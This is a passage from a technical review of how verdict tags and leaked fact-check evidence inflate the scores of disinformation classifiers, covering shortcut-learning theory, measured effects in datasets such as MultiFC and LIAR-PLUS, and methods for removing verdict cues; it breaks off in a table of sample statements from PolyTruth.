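A model that relies on the verdict tag may simply memorise the training examples the tag gets wrong. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with the logistic loss on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature determined the label exactly. Another, the shortcut, was on a scale ten times as large and matched the label 90% of the time. The rest were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut was usually wrong. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and the noise to memorise the exceptions.

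This kind of training favours the solution that separates the classes by the widest margin. Here, the shortcut plus some memorising achieved that margin with smaller weights than the reliable feature needed. A disinformation classifier could similarly memorise the names that occur in untagged false statements. It would then have a perfect training score but be unable to judge a new claim. This result seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models have little shortcut bias. Perhaps the results differ because their data (100 dimensions and 3,200 examples) left less room for memorising.

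A model that has learned the shortcut may still learn to use the claim. The examples that agree with the shortcut now contribute very little to the gradient, so the exceptions make up a growing share of it. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that in capable models this can be enough to overcome simplicity bias. The shrinking errors would then slow learning from the claim's content at first but eventually help it.

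Which of these happens seems to depend on how many exceptions there are. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small network where the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label except in a share λ of the examples. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, and that the shortcut then suppresses the real signal. If λ is close enough to zero, accuracy on the exceptions also tends to zero, even with enough data to learn the signal if the shortcut were absent. In their simulations with a larger λ, part of the network learned the signal later, while another part kept the shortcut.

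In the worked example, the exceptions are the 2,000 untagged false statements, which makes λ 20%. If 98% of false statements had tags, λ would be 1%. The theory therefore suggests that a model may still learn the content of claims at moderate coverage, but is much less likely to when nearly every false statement has a tag. However, the theory assumes a signal that determines the label perfectly, which the wording of a claim rarely does.

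The amount of training data also affects which feature a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The description's length is the length of the rule plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. A complicated rule shortens the description only if it saves more bits on corrections than it adds, and these savings grow with the number of examples. In the paper's experiments with coloured digits, networks switched features in the order this theory predicts.

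In the worked example, tags reduce the benefit of learning to judge content. Without tags, the content signal saves about 1,190 bits over the 10,000 labels. At 60% tag coverage it saves about 680, and at 95% only about 116. A content-judging rule that takes 500 bits to describe would therefore be worth learning without tags or at 60% coverage, but not at 95%.

Ten times as much data would multiply these savings by ten, so the model might then learn the content. But the proportions would stay the same, so at 60% coverage the most accurate rule would still label every untagged statement "true".

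## How much do leaked verdicts raise measured performance?

The direct measurements come from evidence-based classifiers, whose web searches retrieve the verdict along with other pages about the claim. In the most careful comparison, leaked evidence more than doubled a model's accuracy on the same set of claims. No one seems to have made a similar comparison for tags such as "(False)", but arithmetic shows how large their effect could be.

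### Verdicts on claims the model never sees

Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, asked whether evidence-based classifiers really compare claims with evidence. They used 13,581 PolitiFact claims and 5,069 Snopes claims from MultiFC. The evidence for each claim was the snippets (the short extracts under each link) from its top ten Google results, excluding results from the site that had checked the claim.

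Each type of model was trained on the claim alone, the evidence alone, and both. The evidence-only version is a partial-input baseline. It has to give a verdict on a claim it never sees, which should be very hard. Searches for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same pages, and no model could get both verdicts right from those pages alone.

The models were a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), an LSTM (an older type of neural network for text) and BERT (a language model that Google released in 2018). Their macro-F1 scores were:

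| Model | PolitiFact: claim | PolitiFact: evidence | PolitiFact: both | Snopes: claim | Snopes: evidence | Snopes: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| LSTM | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| BERT | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |

Adding the claim to the evidence barely helped any of the models, and BERT did much worse on PolitiFact with the claim than without it. All the scores are low, partly because PolitiFact has six grades, but random guessing would only get about 0.17 there, so the snippets must contain some sign of the verdict. Hansen and colleagues concluded that a claim's truth affects what the search engine returns, but they did not work out how.

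A year later, Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in another paper called *Automatic Fake News Detection*, suggested that the sign was emotional style. They asked in their subtitle whether models are "fact-checking" or "gut-checking". They altered the text to flatten its tone, then measured how much better BERT did with claim and evidence together than with evidence alone.

On Snopes, keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives raised BERT's macro-F1 from 0.295 to 0.340. Adding the claim to the evidence then raised the score by 0.046, whereas before it had lowered the score by 0.003. On PolitiFact, adding the claim never helped. It lowered the score by 0.038 originally, and still lowered it by 0.003 under the most successful treatment.

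The filter that worked best on Snopes keeps nouns, adjectives and verbs, so it leaves verdict words such as "hoax", "false" and "debunked" in the text. Style may well explain part of the signal, but this experiment can't separate it from leaked verdicts.

### The same claims with different evidence

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) tested the leaked verdicts directly in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*. They argue that a search for evidence against a false claim often finds fact-checks because nothing else contradicts the claim. For example, one rumour said that half a million sharks could be killed to make the covid-19 vaccine. Until fact-checkers investigated, no credible source had any reason to write that making the vaccine would not kill sharks.

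One analysis covered 100 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, 75 of which a text-based system could in principle handle. Fact-checkers refuted only 20 of those 75 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For 49 of them, fact-checkers had to know what the claim was based on, such as a satirical article or a misread law.

Glockner and colleagues count evidence as leaked if it contains information that only existed after someone had verified the claim. This covers text that relies on a fact-check of the same claim, as well as some later news. For example, on 5 April 2018 fact-checkers refuted a rumour that Khloé Kardashian had given birth over Easter. A report of the actual birth a week later counts as leaked, even though it contains no verdict. The definition is therefore a little broader than leaked verdicts, but the automatic search in their experiments was mostly for fact-checks,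 using the web addresses of 19 fact-checking sites and words such as "hoax", "debunk" and "rumor".

In MultiFC, this search found leaked evidence for 11,267 of 16,244 false or misleading claims (about 70%). Excluding the site that had checked the claim did not prevent leaks, because other fact-checkers cover the same rumours and ordinary pages repeat their findings. One leaked snippet, from Pinterest, described a story about the singer Merle Haggard's will and included the words "Fake news reports".

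The real share of claims with leaked evidence is probably higher. Glockner and colleagues checked by hand 100 claims that the search had flagged and 100 that it had not, and found leaked evidence for 97 of the flagged claims and 32 of the others. Applying both rates to the whole collection gives about 77%.

They then trained BERT on the same PolitiFact and Snopes data that Hansen and colleagues used, and scored it separately on test claims with and without leaked evidence. The results below are for a model given only the evidence. Micro-F1 pools all the claims, so common verdicts count for more than they do in macro-F1.

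| | Test claims with leaked evidence | Macro-F1, leaked | Macro-F1, unleaked | Micro-F1, leaked | Micro-F1, unleaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 2,111 of 2,717 | 0.597 | 0.221 | 0.592 | 0.230 |
| Snopes | 482 of 1,014 | 0.287 | 0.302 | 0.676 | 0.537 |

Adding the claim to the model's input changed little on PolitiFact, where macro-F1 stayed at 0.597 on claims with leaked evidence and rose to 0.256 on claims without it.

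Much of the PolitiFact advantage came from the titles of the web pages. With only the body text of the snippets, macro-F1 was 0.380 on claims with leaked evidence and 0.241 on the rest. Adding the titles raised the score on claims with leaked evidence to 0.597 and lowered the score on the rest to 0.221. The titles of leaked pages probably often give away the ruling, since titles that simply made the evidence easier to understand should have helped in both groups.

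However, the two groups of claims may differ in other ways. On Snopes, for instance, fact-checkers rated 73% of the claims with leaked evidence "false", compared with 56% of the others. A model that often answers "false" will do better on the first group even if it ignores the leak.

Glockner and colleagues dealt with this by using claims that had both kinds of evidence. They ran the trained model on each claim twice, once with only the leaked snippets and once with only the unleaked ones. They also trained a model that saw only the claim. The last row of this table shows what a program would score by always giving the most common verdict:

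| Input | PolitiFact accuracy | PolitiFact macro-F1 | Snopes accuracy | Snopes macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked evidence | 57.6% | 0.585 | 71.9% | 0.258 |
| Unleaked evidence | 25.8% | 0.259 | 60.5% | 0.260 |
| Claim only | 28.8% | 0.295 | 70.4% | 0.298 |
| None (always "false") | 19.9% | 0.055 | 73.4% | 0.169 |

On the 2,103 PolitiFact claims, leaked verdicts raised the model's accuracy by 32 percentage points. Without them, the model did slightly worse than one that had no evidence.

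The Snopes result is harder to interpret because leaked evidence made the model answer "false" more often. It identified 93.5% of the false claims, up from 73.9%, but only 14.0% of the true ones, down from 33.3%. Accuracy rose because most of the 481 claims are false, but the model still scored lower than it would have by always answering "false", so even with the leak it wasn't a good classifier on this benchmark.

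The 32 points on PolitiFact measure how much this model relied on leaked evidence. They probably overstate how much the leak adds to the best achievable score. The model was trained on both kinds of evidence, with verdicts available for most claims, so it could do well in training without learning to use the rest. A model trained only on unleaked evidence might have used it better. Splitting the snippets also left the model with less text each time. But the automatic search misses some leaks, so the "unleaked" snippets probably still contained a few verdicts, which would make the measured effect smaller.

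### Leaked evidence in other datasets

Other datasets share MultiFC's problem. Glockner and colleagues reviewed ten datasets of real-world false claims and found none whose evidence was both free of leaks and sufficient to justify the verdict. Two of the ten, LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop, take their evidence directly from the fact-checker's article.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, built a program to find such evidence. They collected 91,632 articles from fact-checkers, credible news outlets and unreliable outlets, in roughly equal numbers, and trained a classifier to tell the three apart. Its accuracy was 79.5% from titles and 89.0% from full articles. Adding ratings of each website's credibility raised these figures to 91.5% and 94.4%. But the datasets they wanted to examine did not record where the evidence came from, so they could not use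 the ratings there.

The classifier labelled these shares of the evidence as fact-checks:

| Dataset | Evidence | Labelled as fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR-PLUS | Justifications from PolitiFact articles | 98.5% |
| MOCHEG | Extracts from PolitiFact and Snopes articles | 83.6% |
| FACTIFY, refuted claims | Full articles | 95.0% |
| FACTIFY, other claims | Full articles | 6.4% |
| VERITE | Titles from a web search | 35.3% |
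| NewsCLIPpings+ | Titles from a web search | 14.1% |

The LIAR-PLUS and MOCHEG figures mainly confirm that the classifier works, since all the evidence in those datasets comes from fact-checkers. The 14.1% for NewsCLIPpings+ could include many false alarms, given the error rate on titles.

The problem is most serious in FACTIFY, which pairs refuted claims with documents from fact-checking sites and all other claims with documents from news outlets. A program could therefore ignore the claim and answer "refuted" whenever the document looks like a fact-check. Based on the rates in the table, this rule would separate the 8,500 refuted claims from the 34,000 others with about 94% accuracy.

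Chrysidis and colleagues did not test how filtering out leaked evidence changes fact-checking scores. They expected scores to fall, but thought removing unreliable sources as well would offset some of the drop. Text from a fact-checker also doesn't always reveal the verdict. For example, one title they cite asks whether a NASA photo shows a "portal" on Mars but doesn't answer the question. Their percentages therefore measure how common fact-checkers' text is and can't be converted into an effect on accuracy.

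### Deleting the rulings from PolitiFact articles

Large language models have since replaced BERT in much of this research, and they can judge a claim without training on the dataset. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) tested how much such models gain from leaked verdicts by giving them the text of PolitiFact's own articles as evidence, in an original version and a filtered one.

Three paid annotators spent about three months making the filtered version, at 20 to 25 minutes per article. They deleted sentences that gave the ruling, such as "so the claim is incorrect", and the fact-checker's commentary on the evidence. In an article about a photo said to show a crash in Eminence, Indiana, they deleted the remark that people were mischaracterising an old picture, but kept the fact that it had been taken in Fort Worth, Texas, a year earlier. They dropped 18 of 3,000 claims because the remaining text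 was not enough to judge them.

The filtering shortened the evidence by 17.8% on average. It removed 25% of the text for false claims and 10% for true ones, so PolitiFact's writers evidently comment more when they debunk a claim.

Three small language models then had to choose between five grades, with instructions but no worked examples:

| Model | Macro-F1, original | Macro-F1, filtered | Micro-F1, original | Micro-F1, filtered |
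|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The paper reports an average drop of 22% in macro-F1, but in these results 22 points is the average drop in micro-F1. Macro-F1 fell by about 26 points, more than half its original value. Gemma went from the best of the three models to joint last on micro-F1, so anyone choosing a model by its scores on the original articles would have been badly misled.

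These models could read the ruling in the article and repeat it. They had not trained on the dataset, so they had not learned a shortcut from it. Leaked verdicts can therefore raise scores even if a model has never seen a labelled example from the benchmark.

*Recon, Answer, Verify* also proposes a system whose score drops less when the rulings are removed. One language model breaks the claim into questions, a second answers them from the evidence, and a third gives the verdict after reading only the claim, the questions and the answers. Across five language models, macro-F1 fell by 5 to 9 points. The drop may be smaller because the final step never reads the article, so a ruling can reach it only through an answer. But some versions also had low scores to begin with, which left less room for a drop. With Gemma, the system scored only 0.24 on the original articles and 0.16 on the filtered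 ones. The best version, with Llama 3.1 70B, fell from 0.45 to 0.38.

Verdicts account for only part of the drop in the simpler test. The annotators also removed reasoning that connected the facts to the claim, which a weak model may have needed. The wording of the instructions also changed F1 by up to 10 points in some cases, and the trials of different wordings used the original articles, which could have slightly favoured the original version. This makes Mistral's 11-point drop less convincing than the other two.

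The filtered scores may also still be too high. Some cues remained because deleting them would have made the text useless as evidence. More importantly, a fact-checker had already found and selected all the relevant facts, which nobody has done for a new claim.

More recent work tends to remove verdicts without measuring how much they raise performance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) strips them from fact-checkers' articles before its experiments. *RAEGNet* compares its full system with nine reduced versions, none of which restores the verdicts. Its filtered evidence added only 2 to 3 points of accuracy over using no evidence, and restricting that evidence to items published before the news item lowered accuracy by less than one point. Later evidence can be a problem even when it contains no verdict, which is the subject of *No Hindsight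 for LLM Fact-Checkers*.

### Appended tags

No published study appears to compare the same classifier trained on the same claims with and without verdict tags attached to them. Verma's related experiments on ISOT concern cues to an article's source, not verdicts.

Yudanto and colleagues could have measured the tag's effect, because they collected the TurnBackHoax headlines with "[SALAH]" still attached, but they report results only for the cleaned headlines. On these, their best model, an Indonesian version of BERT, was 90.25% accurate, and the simplest, a word-counting method called Naive Bayes, reached 87.5%. Keeping the tags could therefore have added at most 9.75 points to the best score. The harm to the model could still have been severe, because a model that reached 100% by looking for the tag might have learned nothing else.

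How much a tag raises the score depends on tag coverage and on how well the classifier could do from content alone. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that half the statements are false, only false ones carry tags, and the classifier finds the most accurate rule. Benchmark accuracy then rises by this many percentage points:

| Accuracy from content alone | 30% tag coverage | 60% tag coverage | 90% tag coverage |
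|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 20 | 35 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 10 | 25 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |

The experiments on evidence can't supply the real figure, because a tag would be easier to use than a leaked snippet. A tag always looks the same and is always about the statement it is attached to, whereas leaked evidence varies in wording, appears among up to ten snippets, and sometimes concerns a different rumour. For example, Glockner and colleagues' search matched a claim about HIV in Cadbury eggs with a page about HIV in oranges.

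A missing tag is also a stronger clue to the verdict than missing leaked evidence. In the PolitiFact test set, the search found leaked evidence for 72% of the claims rated "true" and 80% of those rated "false", so its absence is only a weak clue. A classifier trained on this evidence is therefore much less likely to fail like the one in the worked example, which labeled every untagged statement true.

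Other differences suggest a smaller effect for tags. Deleting "(False)" leaves the claim intact, but deleting leaked evidence can also remove facts that a classifier could legitimately use, so part of the drop in those experiments is unrelated to verdicts. Glockner and colleagues' model also had more room to improve, because it was right about a quarter of the time without leaked evidence, while the Indonesian headline classifiers were already close to 90% without their tags.

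## How are verdict cues removed, and what does each method miss?

The simplest way to remove verdict cues is to search for fixed words, which is enough to catch a tag in square brackets. The Indonesian headline classifiers scored close to 90% on text cleaned this way. Verdicts in sentences, in the wording of a claim, in retrieved pages or in pictures need other methods. Researchers have tried at least one method for each, but they have rarely counted the cues that remained.

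### Deleting tags and keywords

Yudanto and colleagues merged the headlines from both websites before cleaning, so every step applied to both classes. They converted the text to lower case and removed web addresses, punctuation and the markers "[salah]" and "[misinformasi]". A keyword list then took out words that could identify the source, such as "turnbackhoax", "mafindo", "salah", "viral" and "video". Finally, they dropped common function words, words of one or two letters, and numbers. The paper prints three headlines before and after:

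| Before | Meaning | After | Words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SALAH] Video "Tank Israel Diserang Pejuang Lebanon" | [WRONG] Video "Israeli tank attacked by Lebanese fighters" | tank israel diserang pejuang lebanon | The tag and "video" |
| [SALAH] Korea Utara Bersiap Luncurkan 500 Rudal ke New York | [WRONG] North Korea prepares to launch 500 missiles at New York | korea utara bersiap luncurkan rudal new york | The tag, "500" and "ke" ("to") |
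| OPM Papua Paksa Warga Tanam Ganja di Halaman Rumah, Sasar Generasi Muda | Papuan separatists force residents to grow cannabis in their yards, targeting the young | opm papua paksa warga tanam ganja halaman rumah sasar generasi muda | Only "di" ("in") |

This method removes the tags, but it also removes details such as the 500 missiles. Sometimes the dispute is entirely about a number. Trump's claim about 700,000 manufacturing jobs, for example, would lose the figure that PolitiFact ruled on.

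The keyword list also backs up the bracket rule. If a program strips punctuation first, "[salah]" becomes "salah", which the bracket rule misses but the keyword list still catches. However, "salah" is also an ordinary word, as in "salah satu" ("one of"), so the list also removes it from headlines that contain no verdict.

The best classifier, IndoBERT, was 90.25% accurate on 513 test headlines, flagging 35 true headlines as false and missing 15 false ones. Without a count of leftover cues or a score on the raw headlines, this result reveals little about how well the cleaning worked. Yudanto and colleagues found that IndoBERT's lead over Naive Bayes, which only counts words, was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), so individual words still separated the two classes well after cleaning. Some of those words are probably topics and names, but Yudanto and colleagues acknowledge that they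 can't rule out leftover cues.

### Four statements and a simple filter

To see where such filters go wrong, suppose one has two rules. The first replaces "(False)" or "(Hoax)" at the end of a statement with the placeholder "[TAG]". The second deletes "false", "fake" and "hoax" everywhere else.

| Statement | After the filter |
|---|---|
| Eastbrook's tap water contains lithium. (Falso) | Eastbrook's tap water contains lithium. (Falso) |
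| The mayor of Eastbrook sold the town's water supply to a casino. Officials denied this. | The mayor of Eastbrook sold the town's water supply to a casino. Officials denied this. |
| The mayor of Eastbrook called the flood warning a hoax. | The mayor of Eastbrook called the flood warning a. |
| The Eastbrook library will close in May. (False) | The Eastbrook library will close in May. [TAG] |

The lithium claim keeps its tag because the filter only matches English words. "F-A-L-S-E" or a misspelling would also get through. A few misses do little harm if they are scattered at random. In the earlier worked example, tag coverage was 60% and the tags raised benchmark accuracy by 10 percentage points. A filter that caught nine tags in ten would cut coverage to 6% and the gain to about one point. But misses tend to cluster. An English-only filter leaves every Spanish tag in place, so coverage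 among the Spanish statements is unchanged, and a missing tag there still suggests "true".

A filter that removes a list of verdict words would miss "Officials denied this." Adding "denied" to the list would be a poor fix, since officials also deny things that turn out to be true, and news reports routinely include denials. The sentence is a verdict cue if a fact-checker added it, but if it was in the original post, it is part of the text to be judged. The wording is the same in both cases, so a filter needs information about where the text came from.

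The flood warning has the opposite problem, because "hoax" is part of the claim and removing it hides what the mayor said. This will happen often in disinformation data, since people who spread false stories often call other things hoaxes. Removing the word would turn "The moon landing was a hoax" into "The moon landing was a". If such broken sentences are more common in one class, they become a new cue to that class.

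Replacing a verdict tag such as "(False)" with a placeholder hides the verdict from a human reader, but not necessarily from a classifier. If only false statements end in "[TAG]", the placeholder carries the same information as "(False)". Replacing tags, as *PolyTruth* did, therefore requires checking that the placeholder is equally common in both classes, so deleting them is safer.

### Deleting whole sentences

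Fact-checkers' articles need coarser treatment because the ruling is spread over several sentences. An early example is LIAR-PLUS, the dataset introduced in *Where is your Evidence* (Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan, 2018). For each statement in LIAR, a program copied the summary under the heading "our ruling" or "summing up" in the PolitiFact article, or the last five sentences if there was no such heading. It then deleted the sentence containing the verdict and related words. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020), which uses the same dataset, describes the rule as removing any sentence with a word identical or similar to the label. The remaining justifications average 89 words.

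The rule misses verdicts that are worded differently, and the paper's own examples contain some. In one justification, the tax data "prove him wrong". Another, for a statement rated "mostly false", includes the phrase "contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts". This is nearly word for word PolitiFact's published definition of that rating, so it identifies the rating as surely as the label would.

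A logistic regression classified this second statement correctly only when its input included the justification. Alhindi and colleagues attribute the success to phrases such as "more to Republicans", which conflicts with the claim, and to words such as "but" and "however". The stock definition of "mostly false" seems at least as likely an explanation, because the model worked with single words, and "element", "ignores" and "critical" would recur across "mostly false" rulings.

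Adding justifications raised the logistic regression's F1 on the six grades from 0.25 to 0.37 over the whole test set, and from 0.12 to 0.38 for "pants on fire", PolitiFact's harshest grade. Part of this gain is legitimate, because the justifications contain real facts about the claims. Alhindi and colleagues did not try to measure how much, since they wanted to show that justifications help and treated the deletion as a preliminary step.

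Deleting a few verdict sentences also leaves text that is recognisable as a fact-checker's. Those sentences had already been removed from the justifications in LIAR-PLUS, but the detector used by Chrysidis and colleagues still recognised 98.5% of the justifications as fact-checkers' text. Human annotators can remove more, as they did for *Recon, Answer, Verify*, where they also cut the commentary. But at their pace, processing the 12,836 statements in LIAR-PLUS would take between 4,300 and 5,300 hours.

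### Rewriting the claim

A language model can remove verdict cues from sentences that deletion would ruin. For example, it can rewrite "There is no evidence that the mayor of Eastbrook sold the town's water supply" as the rumour itself, "The mayor of Eastbrook sold the town's water supply".

Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025), in *M4FC*, used this method for a dataset of 4,982 images and 6,980 claims from 22 fact-checking organisations. They first gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the fact-checker's article and had it extract the claim made about the image. In a second prompt, they gave the model only the extracted claim and told it to keep the content but remove the name of whoever made the claim, padding such as "the image shows", and any word that hints at the verdict, such as "viral", "accurately" or "purported". In a third prompt, they asked for the claim in its original language, again without such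 words.

The second prompt is well designed because it withholds the ruling from the model during editing. The other two prompts include the whole article, so the model could summarise a false story in a more distant tone, as a person who already knew it was false might. Removing the claimant also discards information that often helps in judging a claim.

To validate the results, pairs of paid annotators compared the extracted fields with up to 20 articles per organisation. Both annotators accepted the English claim in 83.2% of cases, and at least one did in 98.8%. For claims in the original language, the figures were 66.7% and 90.6%. Geng and colleagues then checked the test set themselves and found errors in 0.7% of the labels. These checks all tested whether the extracted information was correct. An annotator could accept "Purported photo of a flood in Eastbrook" as a correct claim even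 though "purported" is a verdict cue, so the number of surviving cues is unknown.

Rewriting also adds the rewriter's style. M4FC shows a similar effect in newly generated text. Fact-checkers publish few true claims, so for one version of the dataset, GPT-4o wrote true captions from the date, place, people and event in each picture. These captions average 109 characters, compared with 77 for the real claims, and typically contain more names. If the lengths in both groups followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 characters (an assumed figure), a program that only counted characters would tell the two groups apart about 70% of the time.

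Geng and colleagues therefore advise against training on this version. They consider it safe for testing, because two models that had not trained on the data scored within three points of their results on the version without generated captions. That result covers only those two models, and a classifier trained on the captions would probably learn to use their length as a cue.

The same thing would happen if a language model rewrote only the false claims. Its tidy grammar and uniform sentence lengths would mark the false class, while the true class kept its typos and capital letters. Both classes have to go through the same model with the same prompt, and so do new claims when the classifier is in use, or it will get text unlike its training data.

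### Filtering retrieved evidence

For evidence-based classifiers, the usual remedy is to discard pages that reveal the verdict. *RAEGNet* searches a fixed list of websites with the full text of the news item, keeps the top ten results, and sorts them by whether they appeared before or after the item. It then filters the results in two stages. First, a set of rules removes fact-checkers' pages, copies of the item itself, and snippets with verdict expressions. Then a small language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reads each remaining snippet alongside the claim and labels it "Leakage" or "NoLeakage".

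The second-stage prompt covers the Eastbrook denial. It counts an official denial or confirmation as leakage if the statement settles the claim without any need to compare evidence. A keyword list cannot make this distinction. The rule is meant to make the test harder, and the paper acknowledges that it also excludes some official statements that would help a moderator in real fact-checking.

The paper reports how many snippets survived each stage for two existing datasets and for SSS, its own selection from six sources:

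| Dataset | Evidence published | Candidates | After the rules | After the language model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo-21 | Before the news item | 8,193 | 6,448 | 4,094 | 50% |
| Weibo-21 | After | 9,894 | 7,322 | 4,247 | 43% |
| Fakeddit | Before | 11,727 | 8,456 | 6,757 | 58% |
| Fakeddit | After | 13,791 | 7,333 | 4,618 | 33% |
| SSS | Before | 18,526 | 12,324 | 8,606 | 46% |
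| SSS | After | 21,718 | 9,167 | 6,551 | 30% |

In the rows for earlier evidence, the filter discarded about half of the snippets, which is puzzling because a page published before a news item can rarely contain a verdict on it. Some of these snippets may concern old rumours that had resurfaced. Others may be misdated, as Chrysidis and colleagues warn that the dates from Google's search are not always accurate. But the rules also search for words as common as "true" and "false", so many of the discarded snippets may have contained no verdict. The counts measure how much the filter removed, which may be very different from how much had leaked.

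Annotators who could not see the correct labels later inspected some of the retained evidence and found no direct verdicts. The paper doesn't give the sample size, which determines how much leakage this check could have missed. As a rule of thumb, if none of n random items contains a leak, the true rate is probably below 3/n. Thirty clean snippets would therefore be compatible with a leak rate of up to one in ten, while 3,000 would lower that limit to one in a thousand. The annotators also checked only evidence the filter had kept, so the number of harmless snippets it removed is unknown. The filter doesn't screen the news text, which comes from older datasets, so any verdict cues there would remain.

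Chrysidis and colleagues offer their trained detector as an alternative that needs no list of words. It lets through only evidence it classifies as credible. Without credibility ratings for the websites, it misclassifies about one in five titles, so it would both miss leaks and discard good evidence. The team still deleted the word "Politifact" from article titles before training, so that the detector could not rely on the name.

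### Finding stamps on images

In *RW-Post*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of social media posts with pictures, starting from 13,000 Snopes articles. They removed pictures on which a fact-checker had stamped a verdict. To find them, they had a GPT model transcribe any text in the picture and look for 17 expressions, including "fake", "miscaptioned", "no evidence" and "April Fools' Day". People also inspected some of the pictures.

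This method depends on legible words, so it misses a red cross and may miss a faint or slanted stamp. The list of labels includes "mostly true" and "correct attribution" but not plain "true", although Snopes uses that rating. The model may still catch a "TRUE" stamp, because the prompt also covers similar labels. The method is also likely to mistake other text for a verdict, such as a protester's sign about "fake news".

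Xu and colleagues state that manual checks showed "high consistency" with the automatic results, but they give no figures. Their experiments provide some indirect evidence that few readable verdicts remained in the pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classified 30.6% of the posts correctly from the text alone and 34.5% with the picture added. The two open models gained about two points or lost slightly. If many false posts still had a readable "FALSE" across the picture, a model that can read text in images should have gained far more.

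For M4FC, Geng and colleagues removed marked images by hand, which also works for red crosses. Both teams dropped the affected examples instead of painting over the marks. That was sensible, since a blurred patch in the corner of every debunked picture would also reveal the verdict, just like "[TAG]". But this method loses examples, most of them presumably false, and neither paper reports how many.

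### Treating both classes alike

Cleaning only one class creates a difference between the classes, even if it removes others. If researchers strip punctuation from only the false statements, a full stop indicates that a statement is true. Merging the data before cleaning, as Yudanto and colleagues did, prevents this.

The same filter can still affect real and fake news differently. Deleting "video" probably shortens many hoax headlines and few ordinary political ones, so headline length may replace the word as a cue. In *RAEGNet*, most of the expressions on the filter's list suggest falsehood, so evidence about fake news is more likely to contain them. After filtering, real news in SSS had substantially more evidence than fake news. The paper attributes this to real events getting more coverage, which is plausible, but the filter may have widened the gap. The paper doesn't break down the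 removals by class, so readers can't tell whether it did. A model could then use the amount of evidence as a cue.

### A cleaning procedure and a public record

The order of the steps matters, because some of them destroy information that others need. A sensible sequence would be:

1. Keep an untouched copy of the data, and record for each piece of text who wrote it and when.
2. Follow the fact-checker's links to the original post, article or picture, and use that wherever possible. This makes most of the later steps unnecessary, but it doesn't always work. In a check of 100 articles, Xu and colleagues' program found the right post in 76.4% of the cases that had a link.
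3. Merge the classes, and hide the labels from the people and models that do the cleaning.
4. For each language and source, list the words, brackets and endings that are much more common in one class. This finds tags that nobody thought to put on a list.
5. Delete the tags without leaving a placeholder, and do it before changing capitals or punctuation. Delete verdict words only from text that a fact-checker wrote, so that claims about hoaxes survive.
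6. Rewrite any remaining summaries by fact-checkers, using the same model and prompt for both classes. Screen retrieved evidence for verdicts in other words.
7. Search pictures for stamps with software, then have a person look for crosses and other marks without words.
8. Remove duplicates, and only then divide the data into training and test sets. Two headlines that differed only in their tag are now identical, and one could otherwise end up in each set.
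9. Check random samples from both classes by hand, including items that the filters discarded. If 300 cleaned examples contain no cue, the true rate is probably below 1%.

Readers can judge the result only if the dataset paper documents these steps. Each of the recent papers published part of such a record:

| What to publish | What exists so far |
|---|---|
| The complete word lists and prompts, with the model versions | Geng and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and *RAEGNet* print their prompts; Yudanto and colleagues give examples from their word list |
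| The number of examples that each step changed or removed, by class and language | *RAEGNet* gives counts for each stage, but not by class |
| Tag coverage before and after cleaning | None of the four |
| The size of the hand-checked sample, the cues missed and the harmless text removed | Geng and colleagues report whether extracted claims were correct, but not whether cues remained |
| The same model's score on raw and cleaned data | None of the four |

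The last item would take little work, since anyone who has cleaned a dataset already has both versions. A single search of the raw text would give the tag coverage.

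## What do classifiers rely on after the verdict words are gone?

Without verdict words, classifiers rely mostly on other differences that come from how researchers collected the false and true examples. The two sets usually have different authors, so they differ in phrasing, layout, length and subject. This may be why the Indonesian headline classifiers stayed close to 90% after cleaning. Models that learn such differences often do much worse, and sometimes no better than guessing, when the publisher, event or dataset changes.

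### Claims and corrections

*PolyTruth* tried to deal with verdict tags such as "(False)" and "(Hoax)" by replacing them. It started with 30,243 statements in more than 25 languages that European fact-checkers had debunked between 2009 and 2024. Since the collection contained no true statements, *PolyTruth* used OpenAI's API to write one for each false statement, either correcting it or giving a fact on the same topic. Where no direct correction was available, it took a true statement from a news article. The resulting dataset had 60,486 statements, half of them true.

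Five multilingual language models were trained on 80% of the statements and tested on 10%, with no fact-check contributing to both sets. The best model, RemBERT, was 87.1% accurate, and the weakest, mBERT, was 79.3% accurate. Both scores are above the roughly 75% expected from a content-only classifier when half the claims need outside evidence.

The paper's sample pairs suggest where the extra accuracy may come from. Here are four of the six, in translation:

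| Language | False statement | True statement |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spain will ban gas ovens in homes from 2025. | The government is only considering grants for efficient appliances; no such ban exists. |
| Romanian | The government will bring in a 5% tax on every online bank transaction in 2025. | The finance ministry denies this: there is no bill for such a tax. |
| Latvian | Latvia will abolish the euro and introduce a digital currency, the "LVD", in 2025. | The finance ministry explains that there are no plans to abolish the euro or introduce the "LVD". |
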